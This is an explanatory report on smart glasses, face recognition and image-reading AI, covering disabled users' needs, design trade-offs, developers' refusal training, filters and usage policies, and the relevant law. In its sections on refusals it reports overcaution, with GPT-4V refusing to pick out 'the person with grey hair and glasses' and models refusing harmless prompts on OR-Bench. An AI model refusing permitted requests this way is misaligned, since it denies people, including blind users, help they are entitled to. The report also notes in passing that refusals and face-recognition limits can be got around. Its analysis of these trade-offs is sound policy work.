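Most of the public anger in 2026 concerned filming, which needs no face recognition. In January a BBC investigation found dozens of male influencers who had secretly filmed women with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. One video of a 21-year-old on her lunch break included her phone number and reached 1.3 million views, and strangers began to call her. This account comes from SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), a blog post compiling the British coverage.

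In August the pub chain Wetherspoons told its staff that customers could not record others without consent. ATG Theatres said it would ask audiences to take off smart glasses, and the courts of England and Wales banned them. The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned even those with prescription lenses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026).

On 14 August the Guardian printed letters from people who had seen the benefits of the glasses. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote that most of his customers for them have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One customer, who can hardly read, now has labels and letters read aloud to him. According to SmarterArticles, after a week of headlines about "pervert glasses", Brassington's patients began to worry that strangers would assume the worst of them.

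Colin Hughes, another of the letter writers, has severe muscular dystrophy and can't pick up or operate a phone. He uses the glasses by voice to make calls, send messages and take photos. On his website, Aestumanda (2026), he wrote that losing them to a ban or to stigma would leave him feeling "less safe, less connected and less independent". Hughes describes the backlash as rooted in real harm, but he wants safety rules to distinguish recording from the many functions that record nothing.

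Bystanders can't easily make that distinction. An Economist correspondent had lost the charging case for his pair and was wearing them as ordinary sunglasses when a parent at an open-air play accused him of secretly filming the young cast. He has felt uneasy wearing them since (*How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against 'pervert glasses'*, 2026). He can buy other sunglasses, but Hughes has no such easy replacement.

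The bans disadvantage some disabled people, though a few letters and articles can't show how many have stopped wearing their glasses or stay away from places that ban them. The venues seem to have overlooked this problem, and SmarterArticles found no sign that any of them had consulted a disability organisation first. In October two British charities, the Royal National Institute of Blind People and Guide Dogs, urged venues to allow the glasses as a reasonable adjustment for disabled customers.

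### Selling the glasses only to people with sight loss

British politicians have begun to consider whether the law could limit the glasses to people who need them. In November the safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, told the House of Commons that the government was looking into "restricting the sale to certain users" (Guardian report, quoted in WorldbyStorm (2026), *‘Smart’ glasses, old problems*). On 30 November the Liberal Democrats proposed that buyers should need a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment by a National Health Service low-vision professional (Self (2026), *Lib Dems*). In its statement, *Stop the SpecsOffenders*, the party acknowledges the "life-changing potential" of the glasses for blind people.

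Such a rule would greatly reduce the number of people wearing cameras, but it would also exclude some who benefit from them. Hughes's disability isn't sight loss, so he apparently wouldn't qualify, and neither would Brassington's customer who can hardly read. Owners could still lend or resell their glasses. The rule would also come late, since Meta has already sold more than seven million pairs worldwide, according to Koever (2026) in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* ("Meta has not developed an aid for the blind"). In August the company gave 15,000 pairs, equal to about 0.2% of seven million, to the charity Vision Ireland, enough for every blind or visually impaired adult the charity supports.

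A narrower rule would leave the glasses on general sale and restrict only face recognition. Meta could unlock it for accounts that an organisation such as Vision Ireland has vouched for. Determined people could still get around this by sending video from the glasses to their own program, as the two students behind I-XRAY did with ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses. But the rule would keep face recognition out of the standard product that millions of people own.

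This restriction would take away some of blind people's privacy, because they'd have to tell Meta, or someone Meta trusts, about their disability. In *Disability, Meta glasses, datasets, and MAiD*, Steenhout (2026) already questions who would govern any data about disabled people that the Irish gift might produce. The concern is plausible, since Swedish newspapers found that contract workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from the glasses, some of it from bedrooms and bathrooms.

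### Designs between naming everyone and hiding every face

Companies have proposed or built several partial solutions, which protect against different things.

| Design | What a blind user gets | What remains for the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Description without names | Appearance, expression and clothing, but no reliable way to recognise a friend | The model processes their picture and may describe them wrongly |
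| Recognition of enrolled contacts only | The names of people who have agreed | The program briefly measures strangers' faces to rule out a match |
| Processing on the phone | Less of the user's life goes to a company | The wearer can still learn their name |
| Recording light | Nothing directly, though it may reduce suspicion | They get a warning if they can see the light, but no choice |
| Automatic blurring of faces | Text, objects and surroundings, but no faces | The wearer may still be able to film them |

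Recognising enrolled contacts fits the equality argument best. A friend would agree to be enrolled, pose for a few pictures, and have the right to withdraw later. The program would compare each face it captures only with enrolled faces and delete it at once if none matched. WIRED found that NameTag differed on both points, because Meta could update the stored set of faces and the app kept faces it didn't recognise. Using existing Facebook connections instead of enrolment would fit the argument even less well, because accepting a friend request in 2012 isn't consent to face recognition and an old list of friends may include a former partner.

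Even a small set of contacts produces errors if the program runs all day. Suppose a user has enrolled 50 people and passes 500 strangers. The program makes

$$50 \times 500 = 25{,}000$$

comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it would announce a friend who isn't there 2.5 times a day on average. At 1 in 100,000, this would happen about once every four days. A sighted wearer can look again, but a blind wearer might follow the wrong person or tell a stranger something private. Running the program only when the user asks would cut the number of comparisons, and saying "possibly Anna" would prompt the user to check by voice.

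Processing images on the phone mainly protects people from Meta, by keeping pictures of friends and strangers off the company's servers. It doesn't stop a stalker from using the assistant to identify someone. How much it benefits bystanders depends on which faces the phone stores and for how long.

A recording light shows that a device is filming, but it doesn't show that the device is recognizing people unless the maker designs it to. A blind bystander can't see the light. People have also physically disabled it on Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film covertly (Android Authority). *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Meta introduced measures against tampering in July.

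The glasses Google plans to start selling on 10 December 2026 combine a light with face blocking. Stinson (2026) reports in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* that the camera stops working if someone covers the light, and that the glasses block other people's faces whenever the wearer uses Gemini, Google's assistant. This doesn't affect a sighted wearer who wants to identify a bird. But unless Google makes an exception, a blind father who asks whether his daughter is smiling would run into the same problem that Be My Eyes users complained about in 2023. An exception for enrolled contacts would let him get an answer while keeping strangers' faces hidden.

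Meta has filed a patent for a hardware switch that mutes or locks a device's sensors (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta Working on "Kill Switch" in Face of Overwhelming Disgust*). If such a switch visibly locked only the camera, Hughes could still make calls by voice in a theatre. It wouldn't help a blind customer in a pub, who needs the camera to read the menu.

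## What limits do developers set, and do they hold?

A company that develops an image-text model can limit its use by choosing the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, adding filters, writing terms of use and looking for people who break them. It can also withhold the weights. Releasing them weakens the other limits, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, avoid the monitoring and retrain the model.

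### What a model never learns

If a developer removes private people's names from the training captions, the model can't name those people from memory, even if someone downloads a copy, unless the names are added back through further training. Removing the names doesn't stop a model from comparing two faces or reading a name on a web page.

Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts, as ConductAtlas notes in an analysis of the model's documentation. Such posts often pair a person's name with their face, but this doesn't show that Llama 4 learned to name people from their faces.

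According to OpenAI's *Model Card*, the company collected CLIP's training images only from websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. CLIP still often ranked harmful images first in the Safe-CLIP team's tests.

*Safe-LLaVA* (2026) removed mentions of age, gender, race, eye colour and weight from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4o rewrote the examples, so that "A young Asian man is reading a book" became "A person is reading a book". If a question asked about one of these traits, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a refusal. People checked 500 examples and found such traits in 146. GPT-4o had fixed 132 of those, and had also flagged 28 examples that contained none. The retrained model did about as well as the original on tests without people in them.

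This protects strangers from guesses about their race or weight, but it also removes descriptions that Be My AI's testers had asked for. A blind woman who wanted to know what her grandson looked like in a photo might learn only that it showed a person.

### How OpenAI taught GPT-4V to refuse

In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its first widely available model that could read pictures, to refuse requests to identify people. OpenAI prepared and tested this as follows:

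1. More than 1,000 people tried an early version over three months. OpenAI analysed a sample of their requests from July and August, partly to see how they used the model to identify people. In 20% of the sampled prompts, users wanted a general explanation or description, with questions such as "who is this?"
2. The company assembled test pictures. It took celebrities and members of Congress from public collections, and used photos of employees to represent less public people.
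3. It measured how often the model refused to identify someone and, separately, how often it gave the right identity.

After training, OpenAI's model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people by their faces, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The 0% score therefore suggests that the model had stopped answering, not that it had lost the ability to recognize the faces.

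GPT-4V refused to say whether two pictures showed the same person, and it refused most questions about age or race. OpenAI also trained it to reject requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that a picture can't support, such as which of two people is more dangerous. In the company's tests, it refused all of these requests.

OpenAI made no exception for public figures, counting a refusal to name a celebrity as a success. It left open whether a model should name someone like Alan Turing, and whether blind people should get special consideration. It treated describing people differently from naming them, and planned to allow descriptions in Be My AI.

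### Refusing harmless requests

OpenAI called GPT-4V's refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect", but did not publish how often the model refused harmless requests. That rate matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of refusals.

In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a developer describes trying to get a preview version of the model to choose the best photos from a set. The model would favour pictures in which everyone looked at the camera, but it refused to feature "the person with grey hair and glasses". It could have followed that request without knowing the person's name, and a blind person choosing photos for a family album might well ask for the same thing.

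Newer models also refuse some harmless requests. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which Meta published in April 2026, compared four models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless text prompts that can look harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 8.3% of them and Meta's Muse Spark 8.0%, compared with 2.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OR-Bench doesn't use pictures, so the rates for questions about people in photos could be quite different.

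### Questions about age and race

The *Safe-LLaVA* researchers tested how models respond to questions about the five traits they had removed from the training data. GPT-4o refused every direct question. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused only 2.4% of one set and 8.6% of another.

Both models still mentioned such traits when the researchers asked only for a description. On a scale where 100 means revealing none of the five traits, GPT-4o scored 80 and Gemini 57. *PrivMark* (2026) introduces another test of what models reveal without being asked, using 400 pictures.

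The researchers also told four open models not to reveal such traits, then asked about them, and the models mostly answered anyway. The measured refusal rates depended partly on which model graded the answers. On one set of questions, a GPT model counted 2% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers as refusals, while a Gemini model counted 30%. On questions about weight, the two graders counted 2% and 96%. The researchers had asked both graders not to count hedged answers, such as "possibly blue eyes", as refusals.

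GPT-4o would refuse to help an employer sort job applicants' photos by race, but it would also refuse to tell a blind man roughly how old the person in a photo was, so it did not clearly behave better than Gemini. A fairer test would include both kinds of request and report a refusal rate for each.

Both commercial models are also old by late-2026 standards, and the test didn't ask for names, so it doesn't measure how often current assistants identify people. People can get around refusals, so even a high refusal rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain.

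### Filters around the model

A filter checks what goes into a model or what comes out. OpenAI extracted text from pictures sent to GPT-4V so that its rules for typed requests also covered writing in a picture. It also checked uploads for explicit content. Other filters mask faces in Be My AI and block terms in Flock's police search. According to *Vision*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, Claude doesn't receive a photo's metadata. So it can't read coordinates stored in the file, though it can still use visible clues to the location.

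Filters work best when the picture or wording is itself the problem, as with an explicit upload, and less well when the harm depends on who is asking. Making location answers vaguer, for example, would hinder a delivery driver as much as a stalker.

Companies seldom publish how much protection their filters add. Meta gives one comparison, for requests to help with cyberattacks. Attackers succeeded in 9.0% of attempts against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against the finished Meta AI product, so the product's extra safeguards made little difference in that test.

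### What the companies' rules say about identifying people

Anthropic has the clearest rule on naming people. Its documentation states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so", with no exception for celebrities. Its *Usage Policy* also bans using its products for face recognition to track people without their consent. Under separate guidance on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, users may not have them use face-recognition software or websites. This would rule out the face search engine in I-XRAY.

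The other companies mainly restrict what people do with an identification. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no explicit rule against asking who is in a photo, but ban some kinds of face recognition. Any police or intelligence use needs the company's approval. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) relies largely on what the law requires. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, covers the chat model Grok and doesn't mention face recognition.

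Meta changed its rules twice in 2026. It first dropped six bans based on the European Union's AI Act from its global terms for Meta AI, according to Somantix Ledger's newsletter article *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. By the newsletter's next issue, Meta had added six bans from the same law to its global acceptable use policy, according to Somantix Ledger's *Smaller Changes*. These were apparently the same six bans, and none of them covers naming a person in an ordinary photo.

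| Company | Naming someone in a photo | Face recognition and tracking | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude refuses | No face recognition or tracking without consent | Uses people have agreed to, journalism, some government contracts |
| OpenAI | No explicit rule | No face databases without consent, no real-time remote identification in public | Approved partners, case by case |
| Google | No explicit rule | No biometrics without legally required consent, no tracking without consent | Education, documentary, science, art, substantial public benefit |
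| Meta | Not among the six bans | No indiscriminate scraping of faces for recognition databases | Some bans allow what the law permits |
| SpaceXSI | No explicit rule | No stalking, doxing or violations of privacy | None for these bans |

Usage policies govern what customers may do, so an assistant may refuse to name someone even if its company's policy doesn't mention naming. It may also refuse something the policy allows. Anthropic allows tracking that people have agreed to, including in apps they have opted into. This might cover an app that recognises a blind user's enrolled friends, but Claude would still refuse to name them. OpenAI's ban on real-time identification in public could apply to such an app even if every friend had agreed.

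Many of these rules depend on the user's purpose, which a model can't detect. Anthropic bans locating people from anonymous posts in order to harass them but allows journalism, and a reporter and a harasser could upload the same picture with the same question.

### Monitoring users

A company that runs its own model can look for customers who break the rules. Anthropic has a team for this, and may warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google automatically scans developers' use of Gemini and has a manual process for projects with consistently suspicious activity. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

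Monitoring could catch a business that uploads thousands of strangers' faces a day, but it would probably miss a man who uploads one picture of his former partner, because his request looks much like everyone else's. Monitoring can also expose the pictures of people who have done nothing wrong, including blind users' letters and prescriptions.

### Why CLIP's model card binds nobody

OpenAI set stricter limits on surveillance for CLIP, whose use it can't control, than it does in its current policies. CLIP's model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it works, lists surveillance and face recognition as "always out-of-scope", however well CLIP performs. OpenAI's reason was that the field lacked the testing norms and checks needed to ensure fair use. The card also rules out every deployed use, commercial or not, which includes a family running CLIP in Immich to find its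 holiday photos.

But the card only describes what OpenAI intended. The legal conditions are in CLIP's licence, the MIT License, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, as the software company Roboflow explains. A shop that uses CLIP to look for "suspicious" customers therefore breaks no agreement with OpenAI. Even if the licence had banned this, OpenAI couldn't see what the shop runs on its own computer or withdraw the copies people already have. One version of CLIP recorded about 6.4 million downloads in one month of 2026, though the number of users is probably much smaller because the same person or program can download it repeatedly.

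The model card may still influence careful buyers. For example, a police department's lawyers could ask a supplier why it built a search tool on a model whose developer advised against this use.

### Licences with restrictions, and hosted services

Developers can make their advice on use binding by putting it in a licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who uses the weights to obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy. Meta says the same conditions apply to people who retrain Llama models.

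A licence like this works best against an identifiable business, such as a company that sells camera software, because Meta can sue it. However, Meta first has to learn of the violation, and it provides an email address for reports. A stalker who runs the model at home has little reason to worry about the licence.

Licence terms can also exclude people who would use a model for good purposes. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union, though people there may still use finished products that contain them. A French charity therefore couldn't build a Llama 4 app for blind people, even though blind people in France could use one built elsewhere.

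Developers have much more control over a hosted service, because the model stays on their own computers. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that Microsoft had barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition, and police in other countries from using it for real-time recognition with body-worn or dashboard cameras. Microsoft can cut off a department that breaks these terms. It can also add a safeguard for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open model depends on users to install updates.

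A company can't take back weights it has released, but if it starts with a hosted service, it can still release them later. This is a good reason to wait until outsiders have tested a new model. The reason is much weaker for abilities that open models already have. CLIP and better models of its kind are already public, so withholding another would do little to stop anyone from searching camera footage by description.

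### What closing access costs

Outsiders can test an open model without permission. The face-matching studies by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used only open models, and researchers could attempt the kind of tuning used in Safe-CLIP only because they had CLIP's weights. With a hosted model, outsiders can study the answers but can't change the model's internals. The company may also replace the model before another team can repeat the test.

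Terms of use can also discourage testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" but allows research, evaluation and benchmarking. It isn't clear which rule would apply to a researcher who uploaded hundreds of faces to see how many the model would name. The evidence on current assistants doesn't include such a test. SpaceXSI lets people circumvent its safeguards only as part of an official test team or with its written consent. Companies could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers standing permission to test and access to old versions of a model.

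Developers' limits also disadvantage some disabled people. When OpenAI began masking faces in 2023, Be My Eyes could only ask it to restore descriptions of people. Be My Eyes could have kept the older version running if it had used an open model on its own computers. But in Garg and colleagues' product test, the open model Llama made far more mistakes than GPT-4.1, so users would probably have got more wrong answers about food and medicine.

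A contract with a second hosted supplier might be a better safeguard, if the two companies don't refuse the same requests. OpenAI could also use its exceptions for approved partners to let an app for blind people recognise users' friends who have agreed to be recognised. The only example of such an exception in its policy is work for police, intelligence and national security agencies.

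## What does the law forbid, allow and require?

A usage policy binds a company's customers, but the law also binds someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Most of the relevant laws apply to an act, such as storing measurements of a face or possessing an illegal picture, regardless of the software used. Using the same image-text model can therefore be legal for one search and illegal for another.

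### Collecting faces

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photo of a recognisable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data only when a program processes it in a way that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. A class photo on a school website is ordinary personal data, but the embeddings that a face-recognition program computes from it are biometric. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as their explicit consent.

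The Dutch data-protection authority applied this rule to Clearview AI, which copies faces from the web and sells searches to police. Clearview turns each face into an embedding, and the authority found that the company's business interests gave it no legal basis for doing so, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The authority compared the embeddings to fingerprints, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

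Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 also excludes photographs but covers scans of face geometry, and courts have let people sue over scans made from photographs. Before a private company collects such a scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person, and it may not sell the data.

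People can sue under the Illinois act without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. These sums applied to every scan until 2024, when the state limited each person to one recovery. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the limit also covers cases that were already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A worker whose employer negligently scanned her face 500 times can now claim $1,000 instead of $500,000. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit delivers major win for businesses* (2026) welcomed the ruling, but a company that negligently scans a million people once each could still owe $1 billion.

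Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a system that scans live camera feeds to compile a database. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

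The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, so a program that looks for pictures of one particular person is outside it. LAION's datasets are probably outside it too. They include many faces, but LAION collected the images to train general models and did not build a face-recognition database. The GDPR can still apply in both cases.

### What happened to Clearview's fines

Regulators and courts have taken more action against Clearview than against any other company discussed here, with these results:

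| Case | Penalty or settlement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Reportedly unpaid |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Reportedly unpaid |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first order | Reportedly unpaid |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million and four orders to stop violations | Reportedly unpaid |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million and an enforcement notice | Still in the courts in October 2026 |
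| ACLU lawsuit in Illinois, 2022 | Limits on private customers | In force |
| US class action, approved in 2025 | A payment equal to a 23% stake in the company | Overturned in July 2026 |

The four EU countries' penalties total €95.7 million. The campaign group noyb says Clearview neither challenged nor obeyed these decisions, and that the authorities found no way to enforce them against an American company. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it and called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor.

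Regulators also struggle to collect fines from companies with European offices. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. Unlike Clearview, Google and Meta have property in Ireland that a court can eventually reach.

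In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes it as a test of whether criminal law can work where fines have had limited success. If convicted, the managers could face prison, especially if they travelled to Europe. The Dutch authority has also said it would look into holding them personally liable.

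The British case is mostly about whether the regulator had any power over Clearview. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that it did not, but the Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) held that a company can count as monitoring people's behaviour even if the process is automated and no human is watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers.

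Clearview took this to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. One of the three grounds of appeal is whether the law excludes services for foreign governments (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also denies that it monitors anyone and says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Even a victory for the regulator might not settle the fine, because the higher tribunal had sent the case back to the lower one to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*).

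The most effective measure so far is a permanent American court order that Clearview accepted to settle the ACLU's lawsuit. It bars the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois act, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Since then, Clearview's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, according to the judge in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026). The order worked because Clearview is an American company and can't ignore an American court. But it didn't restrict police searches, the company's main business.

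The class action offered much less. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the lawyers agreed on a sum equal to 23% of its value, due if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Illinois residents would each have received ten shares of that sum, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. The appeals court overturned the settlement because the last group had no representative of its own. It accepted that a settlement could leave Clearview's business model unchanged, so a new settlement may do so too.

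### Identifying people

The AI Act also bans police from using most live remote biometric identification in public, such as a street camera that checks every passing face against a watch list. EU countries may allow it in three situations:

- to search for a particular missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
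- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police also need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first, but must ask within 24 hours.

The ban on live identification doesn't cover searching last week's footage for a face, which the act classes as high-risk instead. Police will normally need approval for each search within 48 hours, though not when first trying to identify a suspect from evidence linked to the crime. Two people will generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law makes an exception for police.

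These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, as reported in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes biometrics among the postponed areas and describes a further grace period for some existing systems. In the meantime, police in the EU must still follow data-protection law, which allows them to use biometric data only when strictly necessary.

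The EU AI Act also bans biometric categorisation systems that infer a person's race, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data, as listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban doesn't cover a chat model that guesses someone's income from a photo of their kitchen, because income isn't on the list and a kitchen doesn't provide biometric data. Nor does it cover a model that infers a resident's religion from a cross on the wall, though the GDPR gives information about religion extra protection.

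The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement. A private person who photographs a stranger and uploads the face to a search engine may still break the GDPR, which exempts only purely personal or household activity. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that a home security camera pointed partly at a public street did not qualify for this exemption. However, regulators rarely hear about individual users, so it is easier to take action against the search engine.

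The same rules could obstruct an assistant that names a blind person's friends. European regulators' guidance on video cameras describes a hotel that uses face recognition to identify VIP guests who have agreed to it. The system must also measure everyone else's face to rule them out, and the regulators consider this unlawful unless the other guests have agreed too. On that reasoning, a friend's consent wouldn't be enough for glasses that scan a whole café. A blind user could argue that the use is personal, but a company that receives the pictures would find that harder to argue. In Illinois, Meta's shelved NameTag feature could have raised a similar question about whether passers-by needed to sign written releases.

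### Is a search for a red jacket biometric?

The AI Act defines biometric identification as establishing who someone is by comparing their biometric data with that of people in a database. On this reading, a police officer who types "person in a red jacket" into a camera search isn't carrying out biometric identification. A jacket isn't part of the body, the officer has no face or fingerprint to compare, and the result doesn't include a name.

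Illinois law likewise excludes physical descriptions, such as height, hair colour and tattoos, from its definition of biometric identifiers. It also exempts state and local agencies and the contractors working for them, so even a wider definition would do little to restrict a police camera network.

The argument for a broader reading starts with the embedding the system stores, which is made from a picture of the whole person and may capture their face, build and hair as well as the jacket. Researchers train such systems to tell individuals apart. If the officer clicks on one result and asks for more pictures of the same person, the system compares one body with many others, which is much closer to biometric identification.

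The narrow reading fits a single typed search better, while the broad reading fits a system that follows a person from camera to camera. A rule that treats both as ordinary video search would not address the greater intrusiveness of tracking.

In the EU, police need a legal basis to search footage of recognisable people, because it is personal data. They must also limit what they keep and for how long. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait, such as religion, gets the same protection as information that states it. A search for "woman in a headscarf" could therefore face stricter rules than one for a red jacket.

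The AI Act bans inferring sensitive traits such as race, but makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and for categorising such data in law enforcement. Police could rely on this exception to sort footage by apparent race, though they would still have to comply with laws against discrimination.

Britain is considering a law that would address description search more directly. The government told Parliament it was asking whether new police rules should cover "biometric, inferential, and object recognition tools". The Home Office's *Options assessment* also leaves open whether to go beyond faces. JUSTICE (2026), a law-reform charity, wants the law to cover any policing tool that identifies, classifies, matches or monitors people, or infers things about them. This would include a search for a red jacket, whether or not a jacket counts as biometric. The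 regulator, the ICO, wants data-protection law to remain central, according to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026).

In the United States, it is uncertain how far the Constitution limits police searches of camera footage. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone-location records. A defendant could argue that tracking him across hundreds of cameras reveals just as much. That argument is weaker if police run a single search of one evening's footage near a robbery, because this resembles an officer watching the tape.

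State laws on camera networks have mostly dealt with number plates. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle or lead to an arrest or citation. Virginia's 2025 law limits storage to 21 days in most cases and allows searches only for certain purposes, such as investigating crimes and finding missing people. Neither law was written for searches of ordinary video by clothing, which Flock Safety's description search offers.

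Some city ordinances are broader. Oakland, California, passed one in 2018 that requires the city council's approval for surveillance technology, including software that analyses pictures of people, after a public discussion of how police will use it. Such an ordinance can cover a new search function that a supplier adds to cameras the council approved years earlier, but only if the city notices the addition.

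### Holding or finding illegal images

Laws on child sexual abuse material mostly punish possession and distribution, so they apply whether someone found a picture with an image-text model or in a chat group. US federal law also makes it a crime to access such material with the intent to view it, so a person can break the law by searching for it even if they save nothing.

The same laws hinder people who want to make models safer. To measure how often an image search returns illegal images, a tester would need a collection that contains some, and possessing it is a crime. Someone auditing a dataset may also have to download illegal images to check them, so the Stanford researchers who examined LAION-5B left that check to a charity with legal permission to do it.

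In November 2025, the British minister Lord Hanson wrote that AI developers are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce such images, so they can't tell whether their safeguards work (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says most companies have had to rely on indirect methods.

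Britain has since begun to change this. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June, let the government write regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for specified offences, including possession. The testers could be AI developers or charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers must make the regulations and then authorise each tester before anyone is protected, and they can attach conditions.

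Despite its name, the "technology testing defence", the power also covers only tests of whether technology can create prohibited material or help to create it. A matching model finds existing pictures, so a retrieval test might not qualify. An audit of data used to train an image generator is more likely to qualify. Parliament wrote the sections with generators in mind, and ministers would probably need a clearer power to authorise tests of search tools.

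American testers have no comparable federal protection. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but this doesn't protect anyone from the stricter federal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told the outlet that Congress should pass a narrow exemption for companies that test their models.

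One American bill aims to remove child sexual abuse images from AI training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI*. Another would limit the liability of companies that store such material for the police. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and then went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

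US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. A company that audits its images therefore takes on work and legal risk that it could avoid by not checking. A testing exemption would reduce the legal risk, but companies would still have a reason not to check unless the law required it.

### Providing access for disabled people

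Accessibility laws require some publishers to describe their pictures. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to certain products and services, including online shops, banking, e-books and phones. If a covered shop shows information only in a picture, it must give customers an alternative. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt, and other companies can argue that a change would be a disproportionate burden.

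The Americans with Disabilities Act covers US state and local governments and businesses open to the public. A 2024 federal rule requires these governments to follow WCAG 2.1, an international web standard under which a meaningful picture needs a text alternative that serves the same purpose. As published, the rule set deadlines of April 2026 for governments serving at least 50,000 people and April 2027 for smaller ones. It exempts some content, such as some archived pages and old social media posts.

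There is no such detailed federal rule for private businesses, and courts disagree about whether the act covers a company that exists only online. A blind customer who sues under it can win legal costs and an order to fix the site, but not damages. Some states also allow damages, which in California are at least $4,000 per violation.

A publisher can use a vision-language model to write the descriptions, but it remains responsible for the result. If a picture shows a tin labelled "peaches", the description "a tin of fruit" doesn't serve the same purpose as the picture, and a confident description of the wrong fruit is worse. The publisher can also catch such mistakes more easily than a blind reader, since its staff can see the picture and usually know what it shows.

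These laws don't help with most of the pictures Be My AI's users asked about. They don't require a relative to describe a wedding photo, and they don't expressly require an AI company to describe faces or name friends.

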